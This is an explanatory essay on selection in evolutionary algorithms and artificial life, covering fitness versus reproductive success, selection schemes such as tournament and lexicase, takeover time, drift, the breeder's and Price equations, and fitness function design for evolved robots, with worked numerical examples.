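# Selection pressures and fitness criteria in evolving artificial systems

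## What evolves in a computer, and what selection acts on

An evolutionary algorithm is a program that repeatedly copies candidate designs with variation and keeps some of them according to a rule. Engineers use these programs to find designs they do not know how to produce directly, such as robot controllers, antennas and work schedules. Biologists and researchers in artificial life (the study of lifelike processes in artificial media) use similar programs to study evolution, because generations pass far faster in a computer than in most animals. In both uses, the outcome depends heavily on what determines which copies persist.

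### Three conditions

The theory of natural selection can apply to things that have no DNA, and even to things that are not alive. In *The Units of Selection*, the population geneticist Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that do the same. He pointed out that the principles include no mechanism of inheritance, so anything that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits may evolve.

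One of his examples is a test tube in which Spiegelman and colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA, an enzyme that copies RNA, and a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and some of the resulting mutants were copied faster than the original. When the mixture contained a chemical that interferes with copying, the original doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. In an hour, the original would double about 14.6 times and the mutant 30 times, so while the ingredients lasted, the ratio of mutants to originals would grow by a factor of roughly 2^15.4, or 40,000. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage. Selection pressure, meaning how strongly differences between candidates affect how many offspring they leave, therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the candidates.

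*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how evolution can work in a computer. A program copies a data structure in memory (replication) and randomly changes some of its elements (variation). For selection, the program either applies a rule that keeps some structures and drops others, or lets structures compete for a scarce resource. Heredity needs no separate mechanism, because a copy with a few changes still resembles its parent.

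Godfrey-Smith (2007) argues in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that parents and offspring need only be more alike than randomly chosen members of different generations. He also corrects Lewontin's third principle, noting that fitness itself need not be heritable. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height runs in families, height will increase in the next generation even if tallness brings no further advantage there.

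Another of Godfrey-Smith's corrections, that a type can have an advantage solely because it reproduces faster, is important for programs that copy themselves. He imagines two types whose individuals split into two offspring, one type every day and the other every two days. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring, so the types don't differ in offspring per individual. But the fast type grows by a factor of 2 per day and the slow type by √2, about 1.41. If both start in equal numbers, the fast type makes up 97% of the population after ten days.

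This also shows that selection can occur without scarcity, a point Lewontin made with two strains of bacteria that divide at different rates in more broth than they can use. The slower strain keeps growing even as its share of the population shrinks. In a computer with a fixed amount of memory, however, scarcity soon drives a lineage with a shrinking share to extinction.

Lewontin's three conditions are best treated as a rule with exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects cases where populations evolve by selection without meeting all the conditions, and cases where a population meets them all but does not change, for example because selection keeps several variants in balance. A population that has stopped changing may therefore still be under strong selection.

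### One generation of a walking robot

Eiben and Smith explain in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* that evolutionary algorithms work on two levels. The genotype is the inherited description of a candidate, which the program can copy and alter. The phenotype is what that description produces when run. Variation changes genotypes, and selection depends on how phenotypes perform.

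Take the example that Lehman and colleagues use, a legged robot that should learn a stable gait, with a score equal to the distance it walks before it falls. Suppose that three numbers describe a controller: how far each leg swings, how many steps the robot takes per second, and how far the right legs lag behind the left, as a fraction of one step cycle. Those three numbers are the genotype. The controller at work in the robot, and the walk that results, are the phenotype. (Eiben and Smith prefer to treat a robot's behaviour as a separate link between phenotype and fitness, though they concede that one could call the behaviour the phenotype, since it is the thing under evaluation.)

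The first generation usually consists of random genotypes. Evaluation then takes four steps in the scheme of the review *Evolutionary Robotics* (2015): turn the genotype into a controller or body, put the robot in its environment, let it act for a while and observe it, and compute a fitness value from the observations. With invented numbers and a population of six, the result might look like this:

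| Controller | Leg swing (degrees) | Steps per second | Left–right lag | Distance (metres) | Offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 35 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 25 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 4.1 | 2 |
| D | 50 | 3.0 | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0 |
| E | 15 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2 |
| F | 30 | 1.2 | 0.85 | 1.5 | 2 |

Under the crude rule used here, the best three controllers leave two offspring each, and the program then deletes the whole first generation. The program copies C's three numbers twice and slightly changes each copy at random. One copy comes out as 27 degrees, 1.5 steps and a lag of 0.48, the other as 25, 1.9 and 0.53. It does the same for E and F. (Many algorithms also recombine, building an offspring from the values of two or more parents.) The program then evaluates the new generation. Suppose C's offspring walk 4.8 and 2.9 metres, E's 2.7 and 1.6, and F's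 2.0 and 1.0.

The average distance has risen from 1.6 metres to 2.5. This is slightly below the three parents' average of 2.6, because half of the random changes made the walk worse and the losses outweighed the gains. The improvement came from dropping A, B and D, and heredity preserved it. If the program had filled the second generation with fresh random numbers, the expected average would have been about 1.6 again. The program repeats the cycle of evaluation, selection and variation until it has used a set number of evaluations or a controller reaches a target.

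Most of this procedure would be the same for a problem other than walking. Eiben and Smith note that in an evolutionary algorithm, only the fitness function and the conversion of genotypes into phenotypes depend on the problem. Selection uses only the scores, so once the encoding is in place, everything the experimenter wants has to be expressed through the fitness function and the evaluator (the code, simulator, person or model that carries out the test). The evaluator can also be a physical machine. Eiben and Smith cite Filipic and colleagues, who evolved ways of operating container cranes and scored them on a real crane.

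### Two meanings of fitness

The word "fitness" causes confusion because biologists and programmers use it for different things. In biology, it describes reproductive outcomes. Godfrey-Smith quotes a textbook by Mark Ridley that defines it as the average number of offspring an individual leaves, relative to the number left by an average member of the population. The number of descendants a candidate actually leaves is its reproductive success.

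A fitness function is a rule, written by the experimenter, that scores each candidate before it reproduces. A table in Eiben's *The most powerful computing in the universe?* (2002) maps the environment in natural evolution to the problem, the individual to a candidate solution, and fitness to quality.

The robots show how much score and reproductive success can differ. C walked almost three times as far as F, yet each left two offspring, because the rule for turning scores into offspring did not depend on the margin. Other rules would have favoured C more. In the next round, the top three were both of C's offspring and the better of E's, so C had four grandchildren, E had two and F had none. Despite its respectable score, F had no more reproductive success over two generations than A, which hardly walked at all.

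A seventh controller might walk 5 metres but be so finely balanced that any change to its numbers would make it fall at once. It would get the highest score in the first generation and leave two offspring, which would fall over and leave none. A somewhat worse walker whose offspring can tolerate small changes would outlast it. This tolerance is not part of the fitness function, but it affects which lines persist because a line has to pass the test again in every generation.

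Because of this distinction, a fitness function also avoids an old charge of circularity made against biological definitions of fitness. C. H. Waddington wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation. Definitions like his invite the charge that "the fittest reproduce most" is an empty truth, as another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Whether or not the charge holds in biology, a program computes distance walked without reference to offspring, and individuals that walk far reproduce only because a programmer wrote code that makes them do so. Whether distance walked was a good thing to reward remains an open question.

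### Imposed and emergent selection

Imposed selection is selection by a criterion that the experimenter sets. Lehman and colleagues compare it to horse breeding, in which people choose the fastest or smallest animals as parents. Breeders influenced other species this way for thousands of years before anyone understood inheritance, but as Eiben and Smith observe, they could only interfere with survival and mating. An experimenter at a computer also designs the genotype, the kinds of mutation and the world the candidates live in.

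In emergent selection, self-copying entities compete for limited resources instead of being scored. Lehman and colleagues list these resources as artificial nutrients, processor time for copying code, or storage space to hold it. Some programs copy themselves before they lose their place in memory, and others do not. An experimenter can count descendants afterwards, but that count does not affect which programs reproduce.

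Godfrey-Smith holds that the line between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, and he seems right about the basic mechanism. The conditions for evolution are the same whether a breeder or a drought removes the slower animals. But the practical difference is large for an experimenter. When she imposes selection, she can compare the written criterion with what she meant, whereas when selection is emergent, she has to work out from the results which traits were favored in the world she built.

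Emergent selection is a matter of degree, and many systems combine it with criteria chosen by the experimenter. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) surveys systems near both ends of this range and one in between. Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures together, using fitness functions for tasks such as moving forward. The self-copying programs in Thomas Ray's Tierra had no assigned score, and their success depended on how quickly they could copy themselves. In Avida, a later system on the same model, programs also compete to reproduce, but they can speed up their reproduction by solving computational problems that the experimenter has chosen. Even Tierra had a human-made rule that affected selection, since its operating system removed older programs when memory filled up.

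### Origins

The idea is about as old as the modern computer. In the late 1940s John von Neumann began to work out how a machine could copy itself and pass on mutations, but according to Taylor, no one had run the design on a computer by von Neumann's death in 1957. Nils Barricelli in the early 1960s, and Michael Conrad and Howard Pattee in 1970, ran small digital ecosystems, with limited success at evolving complex behaviour. Engineers meanwhile developed methods that select by score. Lawrence Fogel and colleagues published a book on evolutionary programming in 1966, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies in the 1960s and 1970s, mainly for numerical and engineering problems, and John Holland set out genetic algorithms in a 1975 book. By Eiben's account, these schools worked separately for about fifteen years and merged in the early 1990s as evolutionary computing,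 just as John Koza's genetic programming added a method for evolving computer programs. Artificial life took shape as a field from the late 1980s and revived interest in self-copying programs, with Tierra in 1991 and Avida in 1993. In the 2020s researchers began to use large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on text and code, to write variations in place of random mutation. Such variation is far from blind, but Godfrey-Smith had argued well before LLMs existed that evolution does not require random variation. He added that when variation is not random, selection may explain less of the result, because the source of the variations explains part of it.

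### Which property did selection favour?

In the table of six robots, every controller that left offspring swings its legs by 30 degrees or less, and every controller that left none swings them by 35 or more. This pattern does not establish that evolution favoured a narrow swing. Perhaps the lag between left and right mostly determined which controllers left offspring, and those controllers happened to have narrow swings too.

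Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, distinguishes selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. There is selection of a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it, and selection for a trait when having it causes them to survive and reproduce better. His example is a toy that sorts marbles through round holes. In one batch, all the round marbles are red and none of the square ones are, so only red marbles fall through. There is selection of red marbles, but the toy selects for roundness. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom Sober was arguing against, doubted that there could be a general theory of selection for traits, but he accepted this conclusion about the toy because its mechanism would also have let a green round marble through.

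That kind of test is easy to run on a computer. To find out whether the narrow swing matters, the experimenter can widen controller C's swing to 40 degrees, leave the other two numbers alone and measure the distance again. This is usually impossible with a fossil or a wild population.

The test shows which features of a controller produce distance, but not whether distance was the right thing to reward. Lehman and colleagues' imagined engineer wanted a stable gait and chose distance as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality she cared about. A controller that covered the same distance in another way, such as one long lunge before falling, would score just as well and leave just as many offspring. So for any design that persists, in a scored or unscored population, the experimenter has to find out which of its properties was selected for and whether that is the property they wanted.

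## How scores are turned into offspring

A selection scheme is the rule that turns a generation's scores into a list of parents. The scheme used for the walking robots gave each of the best three controllers two offspring, but other schemes can produce quite different populations from the same scores.

### Choosing parents

Fitness-proportionate selection gives each candidate a chance equal to its share of the total score:

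p_i = f_i / Σf

Here f_i is the score of candidate i and Σf is the sum of all the scores. The six robots walked 9.6 metres in total and controller C walked 4.1 of them, so C has a 43% chance each time the program picks a parent. The usual implementation is a roulette wheel on which each candidate has a slot whose width is proportional to its probability. The program spins the wheel once for each parent. Over six spins C comes up 2.6 times on average, but it could come up six times or never. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) describes a version with much less random variation, called stochastic universal sampling. The program spins the wheel once and picks the six parents with equally spaced pointers, so C is picked either two or three times.

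Rank selection sorts the candidates by score and uses only their order. In the common linear version, the expected number of offspring falls in equal steps, for example from 2 for the best candidate to 0 for the worst. Tournament selection draws s candidates at random, makes the best of them a parent, and repeats this until there are enough parents. Truncation selection discards every candidate below a cutoff and treats the rest equally, as in the robot example.

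The expected numbers of offspring for the six robots are as follows, assuming that each tournament draws different robots:

| Controller | Distance (metres) | Proportionate | Linear rank, or tournament of 2 | Tournament of 3 | Top half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4.1 | 2.56 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2 |
| E | 2.2 | 1.38 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| F | 1.5 | 0.94 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
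| A | 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Linear ranking and tournaments of two share a column because they give the same expected numbers of offspring, a result that Goldberg and Deb called "quite remarkable" in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (1991). They thought the strongest point in favour of tournaments might be that many processors can run them side by side, since each tournament needs only s scores, while the other schemes need the total score or the full ranking.

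Programmers often add elitism, which copies the best candidate into the next generation unchanged. Without it, an algorithm can lose its best solution by chance. Cantú-Paz, in *Selection Intensity in Genetic Algorithms with Generation Gaps* (2000), cites experiments by De Jong and Sarma in which this happened even though the best solution made up 10% of the initial population.

Deleting low-scoring candidates can create strong selection pressure even when the choice of parents favors high scorers only weakly or not at all. Darrell Whitley's algorithm Genitor adds one offspring at a time and deletes the worst candidate to make room. Goldberg and Deb calculated that even if Genitor picked its parents at random, copies of the best candidate would multiply by about 2.7 in the time it takes to produce one population's worth of offspring. Tournaments of two with full replacement would only double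 them in that time.

### Scores that are far apart or close together

If C had walked 41 metres instead of 4.1, proportionate selection would give it 88% of the wheel and an expected 5.3 of the six offspring, so the other five lineages would nearly vanish in one generation. Under rank or tournament selection, C's expected number of offspring would not change. This difference matters even more if the 41 metres came from a faulty measurement.

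If all the robots walk about 100 metres farther late in a run, with the same gaps between them, C walks 104.1 metres and D walks 100.3. Proportionate selection then gives C an expected 1.02 offspring and D 0.99, so there is hardly any selection. The order of the robots has not changed, so the rank and tournament columns stay the same.

Goldberg and Deb defined takeover time as the number of generations until copies of the best candidate fill all but one place in the population under selection alone. If n candidates start with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, proportionate selection takes about n ln n − 1 generations, or roughly 460 for a population of 100. Poor candidates disappear quickly, but the last competitors take very long to eliminate because they score almost as well as the best one.

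Rescaling the scores helps. Raising every score to the tenth power cuts the 460 generations to about 46. But the experimenter has to choose the power, and one that works early in a run may be wrong later. Ranks and tournaments avoid this problem, but they ignore the size of the differences between scores, which is sometimes informative.

### Selection intensity

Comparing schemes requires a measure of pressure that does not depend on metres or points. Selection intensity is the average score of the selected parents minus the average score of the population, divided by the population's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread):

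I = (mean of selected − mean of population) / standard deviation

The robots' population mean was 1.6 metres, with a standard deviation of 1.28. The top three averaged 2.6 metres, 1.0 above the population mean, so the selection intensity was 1.0 / 1.28, or 0.78.

If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), each scheme has a fixed intensity. For tournaments of size s, it equals the expected value of the best of s random draws from a standard normal distribution. *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* (Miller and Goldberg, 1995) develops this approach into a way of predicting how fast an algorithm converges. The table below gives intensities calculated from the formulas that Cantú-Paz collects. The last column gives the share of a large population that leaves no offspring, based on *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes*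 (Motoki, 2002).

| Scheme | Selection intensity | Candidates without offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament of 2 | 0.56 | 43% |
| Tournament of 3 | 0.85 | 50% |
| Tournament of 5 | 1.16 | 61% |
| Tournament of 7 | 1.35 | 67% |
| Tournament of 10 | 1.54 | 73% |
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 57% |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 80% |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 90% |

The percentages for tournaments are higher than those Blickle and Thiele published in the 1990s. They estimated 25% for tournaments of two, but Motoki points out that they used the expected distribution of scores after selection, which leaves out good candidates that go unselected by chance. His formulas matched his simulations.

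Two selection schemes with similar intensity can remove different amounts of variety. A tournament of seven and a cutoff at the top fifth raise the average score by about the same amount, but the cutoff leaves 80% of candidates without offspring and the tournament 67%. Cantú-Paz repeats Thomas Bäck's rule of thumb that, of two schemes with equal intensity, the one that leaves more variation in the scores is preferable.

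The intensity of proportionate selection varies with the scores, since it equals their standard deviation divided by their mean. It is 0.80 for the original robots and about 0.013 if each of them walks 100 metres farther.

### Takeover and premature convergence

How quickly a good candidate spreads is easiest to calculate for tournaments. Take a population of 100 in which one candidate is better than the other 99, with no mutation or recombination. Let P be the share of the population that consists of copies of the better candidate. A tournament fails to pick one of these copies only if all s contestants come from the rest of the population, which happens with probability (1 − P)^s. So the expected share in the next generation is

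P' = 1 − (1 − P)^s

Applying the formula repeatedly, starting from P = 0.01, gives these percentages:

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 7.7 | 14.9 | 27.5 | 47.4 | 72.4 | 92.4 | 99.4 | 100 |
| s = 7 | 1 | 6.8 | 38.9 | 96.8 | 100 | | | | | | |

In a population of 100, copies of the best individual take over in nine or ten generations with tournaments of two and in four with tournaments of seven. While the copies are rare, their number grows each generation by a factor of about s, the tournament size. For a large population of size n, Goldberg and Deb approximate the takeover time as (ln n + ln(ln n)) / ln s, which gives 8.8 and 3.2 generations here. For truncation selection, a formula in the lecture slides *Evolutionary Computing* gives 6.6 generations if the top half of the population reproduces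 and 2.9 if the top fifth does.

Fast takeover is good only if the winner is close to the best design available, which it usually isn't in the first generation. A controller that walks poorly may be two small changes away from an excellent gait. With tournaments of seven, those changes have about three generations to arise in its lineage before copies of the current leader make up 97% of the population. With tournaments of two, they have eight or nine. After takeover, only mutation can produce anything new, because recombination is mixing identical parents. Researchers call it premature convergence when a population settles on a mediocre design in this way.

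Goldberg and Deb describe how a population can lose good values one by one when the genotype has many parts. Useful values spread first in the parts that affect the score most. Values in parts with a small effect spread or vanish depending on which of the large-effect values they share a genotype with, so a slightly harmful value can become universal because it appeared alongside a very useful one. Mutation can restore a single lost value fairly soon, but if several have to return together, the expected wait grows exponentially with their number.

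Very weak selection fails because a lineage grows only if selection multiplies it faster than mutation and recombination damage it. With tournaments of two, a rare superior type roughly doubles each generation, so more than half of its offspring must keep the quality that made it superior. With tournaments of seven, just over one in seven must. The finely balanced robot that walked 5 metres but had no offspring able to stand would die out with either tournament size.

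Cantú-Paz tested how selection intensity affects speed on a toy problem in which the score is the number of ones in a string of 500 binary digits. A formula from earlier work by Mühlenbein and Schlierkamp-Voosen predicts convergence after (π/2) × √500 / I generations, where I is the selection intensity. This gives 62 generations for tournaments of two and 26 for tournaments of seven. His populations of 500 were large enough to reach the perfect string every time, so stronger selection would have been faster on this problem. But he notes that stronger selection generally needs a larger population to succeed, which requires more evaluations per generation. He expected some combination of population size and selection pressure to minimize the total work, but he had no general theory for finding it.

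Selection pressure can also change during a run. In *Parameter Control Methods for Selection Operators in Genetic Algorithms*, Vajda, Eiben and Hordijk compared ways of varying it on three groups of test functions and found that doing so often improved performance. Other methods keep an archive of different designs so that no single lineage can crowd out the rest.

### Drift

The takeover table shows expected shares, and a real run may depart from them, especially in the first generation, when there is only one copy of the better candidate. With 100 tournaments of two, there is a 13% chance that the population loses this best member because no tournament draws it. With tournaments of seven the chance is below 0.1%, and with elitism it is zero.

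Random changes of this kind in a population's makeup are called genetic drift. Gulayeva and colleagues isolated it by giving every candidate the same score and switching off mutation and recombination. They started from random strings of 100 binary digits, selected parents by roulette wheel, and waited until every string in the population was identical. Over 100 runs per setting, this took an average of 205 generations in populations of 100, 394 in populations of 200 and 818 in populations of 400. Drift alone therefore removed all the variety in about twice as many generations as there were candidates.

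The sampling method strongly affects how quickly a population loses variety. With stochastic universal sampling, every candidate gets exactly one copy when scores are equal, and none of the populations had become uniform when the researchers stopped them after 100,000 generations. Larger populations usually keep their variety longer, but they often lost it faster in one ranking scheme, where each candidate's chance of reproducing is a fixed fraction of that of the candidate ranked just above it. The fixed fraction concentrates reproduction in a set number of top ranks, which make up a smaller share of a larger population.

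An advantage as large as the one in the takeover example usually spreads faster than drift acts, since ten generations is far less than 200, but a small advantage often does not. Under roulette-wheel selection in a population of 100, a candidate that scores 1% above average has a 36% chance of leaving no offspring, compared with 37% for an average candidate. So a trait that every member of a small population shares may have spread by luck. In Sober's terms, there may have been no selection *of* it, let alone selection *for* it.

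### Predicting the next generation

Intensity describes the parents, but an experimenter mostly cares about the offspring. Animal and plant breeders connect the two with the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is how far the selected parents' average lies above the population average, and the response, R, is how far the offspring's average lies above the population average. The heritability, h², is roughly the share of their advantage that the parents pass on. For the robots, S was 1.0 metre and R was 0.9 metres (the average rose from 1.6 to 2.5), so the heritability in that generation, R/S, was 0.9.

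Since S equals the intensity I times the standard deviation σ, the equation can also be written R = h²Iσ. Raising I brings a larger gain now, but it usually reduces variety, measured by σ, which reduces the gain in the next generation.

*forqs* (2013), which introduces a program for simulating genomes, tested the breeder's equation on a trait controlled by ten genes of equal effect. The simulations kept the top 20, 40, 60 or 80% of individuals as parents, at heritabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the responses agreed with the prediction. The equation assumes that the inherited part of the trait follows a bell curve. *An alternative to the breeder's and Lande's equations* (2013) argues that this cannot stay exactly true, because the parents left after one round of selection no longer follow that curve. The equation is therefore safest to use for predicting only the next generation.

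George Price's equation needs no bell curve. It splits the change in the average of any trait z into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

Here w is the number of offspring a candidate leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference between a parent's trait and the average of its offspring. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if candidates with more of the trait leave more offspring, and negative if they leave fewer. E is the average over the population. The first term is the change due to selection, and the second is the change due to offspring differing from their parents.

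For the robots, w̄ is 1, and the covariance between number of offspring and distance is 1.0 metre. C's offspring averaged 0.25 metres less than C, E's averaged 0.05 metres less than E, and F's matched F, so the second part is −0.1 metres. The two parts add up to the observed gain of 0.9 metres.

The Price equation is true by definition for any set of parents and offspring, so it can't be used to predict anything unless someone supplies the covariance for the next generation. *Universal statistics of selected values* (2016) quotes Price's complaint that no general theory of selection existed, from a manuscript he apparently wrote after publishing the equation. So it is probably a mistake to treat the equation as that theory, as people often do.

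### Traits that move together

Price's equation applies equally to traits that the fitness function does not include. The six robots swung their legs by 32.5 degrees on average, and the three that reproduced averaged 23.3. The covariance between offspring and leg swing was therefore −9.2 degrees, and selection on distance reduced average leg swing by that amount in one generation. Breeders call this a correlated response.

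Its size depends on how strongly the two traits go together across generations. If b is the slope of the line that relates a trait y in the offspring to a trait x in their parents, then selecting on x moves y by

R_y = b × S_x

Suppose that for every extra metre a parent walks, its offspring draw 3 watts more power. Selecting parents that walk 1 metre farther than average raises power use by 3 watts in the next generation, even though no one selected for that increase.

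The correlation between distance and power use can have two causes. Longer walks may require stronger motor movements, in which case recombination will not separate the two. Or the best early walker may have happened to carry a setting that wastes power and affects nothing else. Recombination can then put the good gait into a genotype without that setting. If the program uses mutation alone, every descendant of that walker starts with both the gait and the wasteful setting, and loses the setting only when a mutation happens to change it. An experimenter who cares about power use therefore has to measure it, because a rising distance score does not show whether power use is rising too.

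### Selecting without a total

All of these schemes use a single score for each candidate. That score is often a sum over many tests, so it doesn't show which tests the candidate passed. Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012, uses the result of each test separately. As *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes it, the program starts with the entire population each time it needs a parent and puts the tests in random order. It keeps only the candidates that do best on the first test, then only the best of those on the next test, and so on. It stops when one candidate is left, or picks one at random if several remain after the last test.

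Three programs with these errors show the difference:

| Program | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Z | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

A tournament on total error picks X whenever X takes part. Lexicase selection never picks X, because X is not the best on any case. It picks Y if case 1 or 2 comes first and Z if case 3 or 4 does, so each becomes a parent half the time. Y solves the first two cases and Z solves the other two, so recombining them may produce a program that solves all four. Keeping both specialists also preserves variety without a separate rule.

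Whether it is right to drop X depends on the problem. When errors are exact numbers, ties are rare, so the first case in the shuffled order would usually determine the choice on its own. Epsilon-lexicase selection therefore keeps every candidate whose error lies within a tolerance ε of the best. With ε = 1, X survives every case in every order, while Y and Z each fail at some point, so X goes from never being a parent to always being one. *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the setting can substantially influence performance, and uses AI agents to choose and configure the selection method, which the experimenter usually does.

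*Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (2026) compares epsilon-lexicase selection with two kinds of tournament on symbolic regression, the task of evolving formulas that fit data. Epsilon-lexicase did better than a dominance-based tournament on 13 datasets and worse on 5. It did better than a Pareto tournament on 10 and worse on 2. Both tournaments compare candidates on more than one criterion, so we can't tell from these results how lexicase would do against a plain tournament on total error. The Pareto tournament trained significantly faster, partly because it favours simple formulas, which take less time to evaluate.

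Lexicase selection is slow because choosing each parent may involve going through many cases. Down-sampling, a popular remedy, tests each generation on only a subset of the cases and uses the saved evaluations to run more generations. In a broad set of symbolic regression tests with a fixed number of evaluations, epsilon-lexicase with down-sampling performed better than all the other methods. But down-sampling can also be used with tournament selection, which takes less computation. *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed* (Geiger, Briesch and colleagues, 2025) reopened the question of whether lexicase selection is worth the extra computation. The 13-to-5 result does not answer that question, because it compares accuracy without letting the faster method use the time it saved.

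## How a fitness function is written

A selection scheme acts only on the scores it receives. In the walking-robot example, the score was the distance walked before falling. An experimenter would have to make several decisions to program even this simple score.

### The choices behind a score

The designer of a fitness function for a walking robot has to set the test conditions: the floor, the starting position, how long the robot may walk and how many attempts it gets. She then chooses what to measure, perhaps metres travelled and watts drawn, and how to combine the measurements so that selection can compare robots. She also decides what to forbid, such as leaving the test area, and how heavily to penalise violations. Finally, she has to limit the computing time per test, because a run may need thousands of tests.

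Any of these choices can change the winner. Suppose one controller walks 5 metres in four attempts out of five and falls immediately in the other, while a rival walks 3 metres every time. The first wins if fitness is the average distance (4 metres against 3), but the second wins if fitness is the distance walked in the worst attempt (3 metres against 0), so only the worst-case score selects for reliability.

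Floreano and Mondada ran a well-known experiment of this kind in 1996. They evolved neural networks to drive a Khepera, a wheeled robot 5 centimetres across, around a maze-like loop without hitting the walls. Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2009), in *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, write the score at each moment as

f = mean(v_l, v_r) × (1 − √|v_l − v_r|) × (1 − s)

Here v_l and v_r are the speeds of the left and right wheels, and s is the reading of the most active proximity sensor. The three factors reward speed, driving straight and staying away from walls, and the program averages f over the whole trial. Because the factors are multiplied, a robot that stands still scores zero however far it is from a wall.

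With all values scaled from 0 to 1, a robot whose wheels both turn at 0.7 while s is 0.1 scores 0.63. If the wheels turn at 0.8 and 0.6 instead, the score falls to 0.35. Because of the square root, even a gentle turn reduces the score for that moment by almost half. After 50 generations on this track, the best network could drive around indefinitely without a collision.

In a follow-up experiment, Floreano and Mondada gave the robot a simulated battery, and it was supposed to return periodically to a charging place marked by a light. They dropped the factor for driving straight from the formula and added no term for the light or the battery. The test conditions still created pressure to return, because a robot that ran out of energy could not keep earning points. What a fitness function selects for therefore depends on the whole test, not just the formula.

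### Fitness landscapes

A fitness landscape assigns every possible genotype a height equal to its score. For a controller with two numbers, leg swing and steps per second, the landscape can be drawn as a map with those numbers as coordinates. The population is a cluster of points on the map. Mutation scatters offspring around their parents, and selection keeps those that land higher. Premature convergence happens when the population gathers on a low hill while a higher one exists elsewhere.

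Each additional number in the genotype adds a dimension, so nobody can draw the fitness landscape of a neural network with hundreds of connections. The method of variation determines which genotypes are neighbours. Two programs that differ in forty characters are far apart if each mutation changes one character, but an LLM may turn one into the other in a single rewrite.

Nelson and colleagues describe the fitness landscapes in evolutionary robotics as extremely rugged and mostly impossible to characterize. Nobody can tell a good neural network from a bad one by reading its weights, so the only way to learn a network's fitness is to test it. They also warn that smoothing a landscape usually means building in the designer's idea of the solution. Some landscapes are also deceptive, meaning that rising scores lead away from the best design.

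### Goals with nothing to climb

A fitness function that rewards only success can fail to distinguish between random controllers. Suppose a robot has to find objects, carry them to a nest and drop them there, and its score is the number of objects in the nest at the end. If the objects are far apart, a random controller will almost certainly deliver none and score zero.

Suppose a controller has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a delivery. Nelson and colleagues found that experiments typically used populations of 20 to 100 and ran for 20 to 300 generations, so even a large experiment would make about 30,000 attempts and have roughly a one in four chance of producing at least one delivery. Until the first delivery, every controller scores zero, so the fitness landscape is flat and only drift changes the population. Researchers call this the bootstrap problem. Roulette-wheel selection would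 not even work, since the width of every slot would be zero divided by zero.

The usual solution is to reward partial progress. The experimenter can give points for approaching an object, then for picking it up, then for carrying it towards the nest. She can also start with an easier task and make it harder once the population can do it. Avida, for instance, rewards simple logic functions on the way to harder ones.

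These rewards are based on a guess about the route. For example, a robot that should reach a light might earn more the closer it gets. In an open room the guess is right. In a building, a robot 1 metre from the light but on the wrong side of a wall may have 12 metres of corridor ahead of it, yet it scores higher than a robot 5 metres away with a clear path.

Nelson and colleagues sorted fitness functions by how much of this knowledge they contain:

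| Class | What earns a score | Designer's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Reproducing the recorded inputs and outputs of a known solution | Very high |
| Behavioural | Actions the designer expects to help, such as turning when a front sensor is active | High |
| Functional incremental | A simple skill first, then more complex ones | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | Full or partial completion of the task, plus actions that should help | Moderate |
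| Environmental incremental | The same task in increasingly difficult surroundings | Moderate |
| Competitive | Outdoing other robots in the same arena | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | Success at the task by any means | Very low |

Behavioural and tailored functions were by far the most common, and designers mostly wrote them by trial and error. Nelson and colleagues argued that, for complex tasks, behavioural and incremental functions mainly refine strategies that humans already had in mind, so some form of aggregate selection seems necessary. They suggested using a tailored function until some robots can do the task, even if badly, then selecting only on success or failure and letting the robots compete.

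The evidence for this is fairly thin. The most complex behaviours they found combined three or four simpler ones, and three of the four research efforts that achieved this used functions with relatively little built-in knowledge. But they also note that most failed experiments go unpublished. This probably inflates the apparent success of aggregate functions more than that of the others, because aggregate functions are the most likely to produce nothing at all. Eight of the ten experiments they list with aggregate functions evolved some kind of locomotion, which has hardly any bootstrap problem because a random controller usually moves a little.

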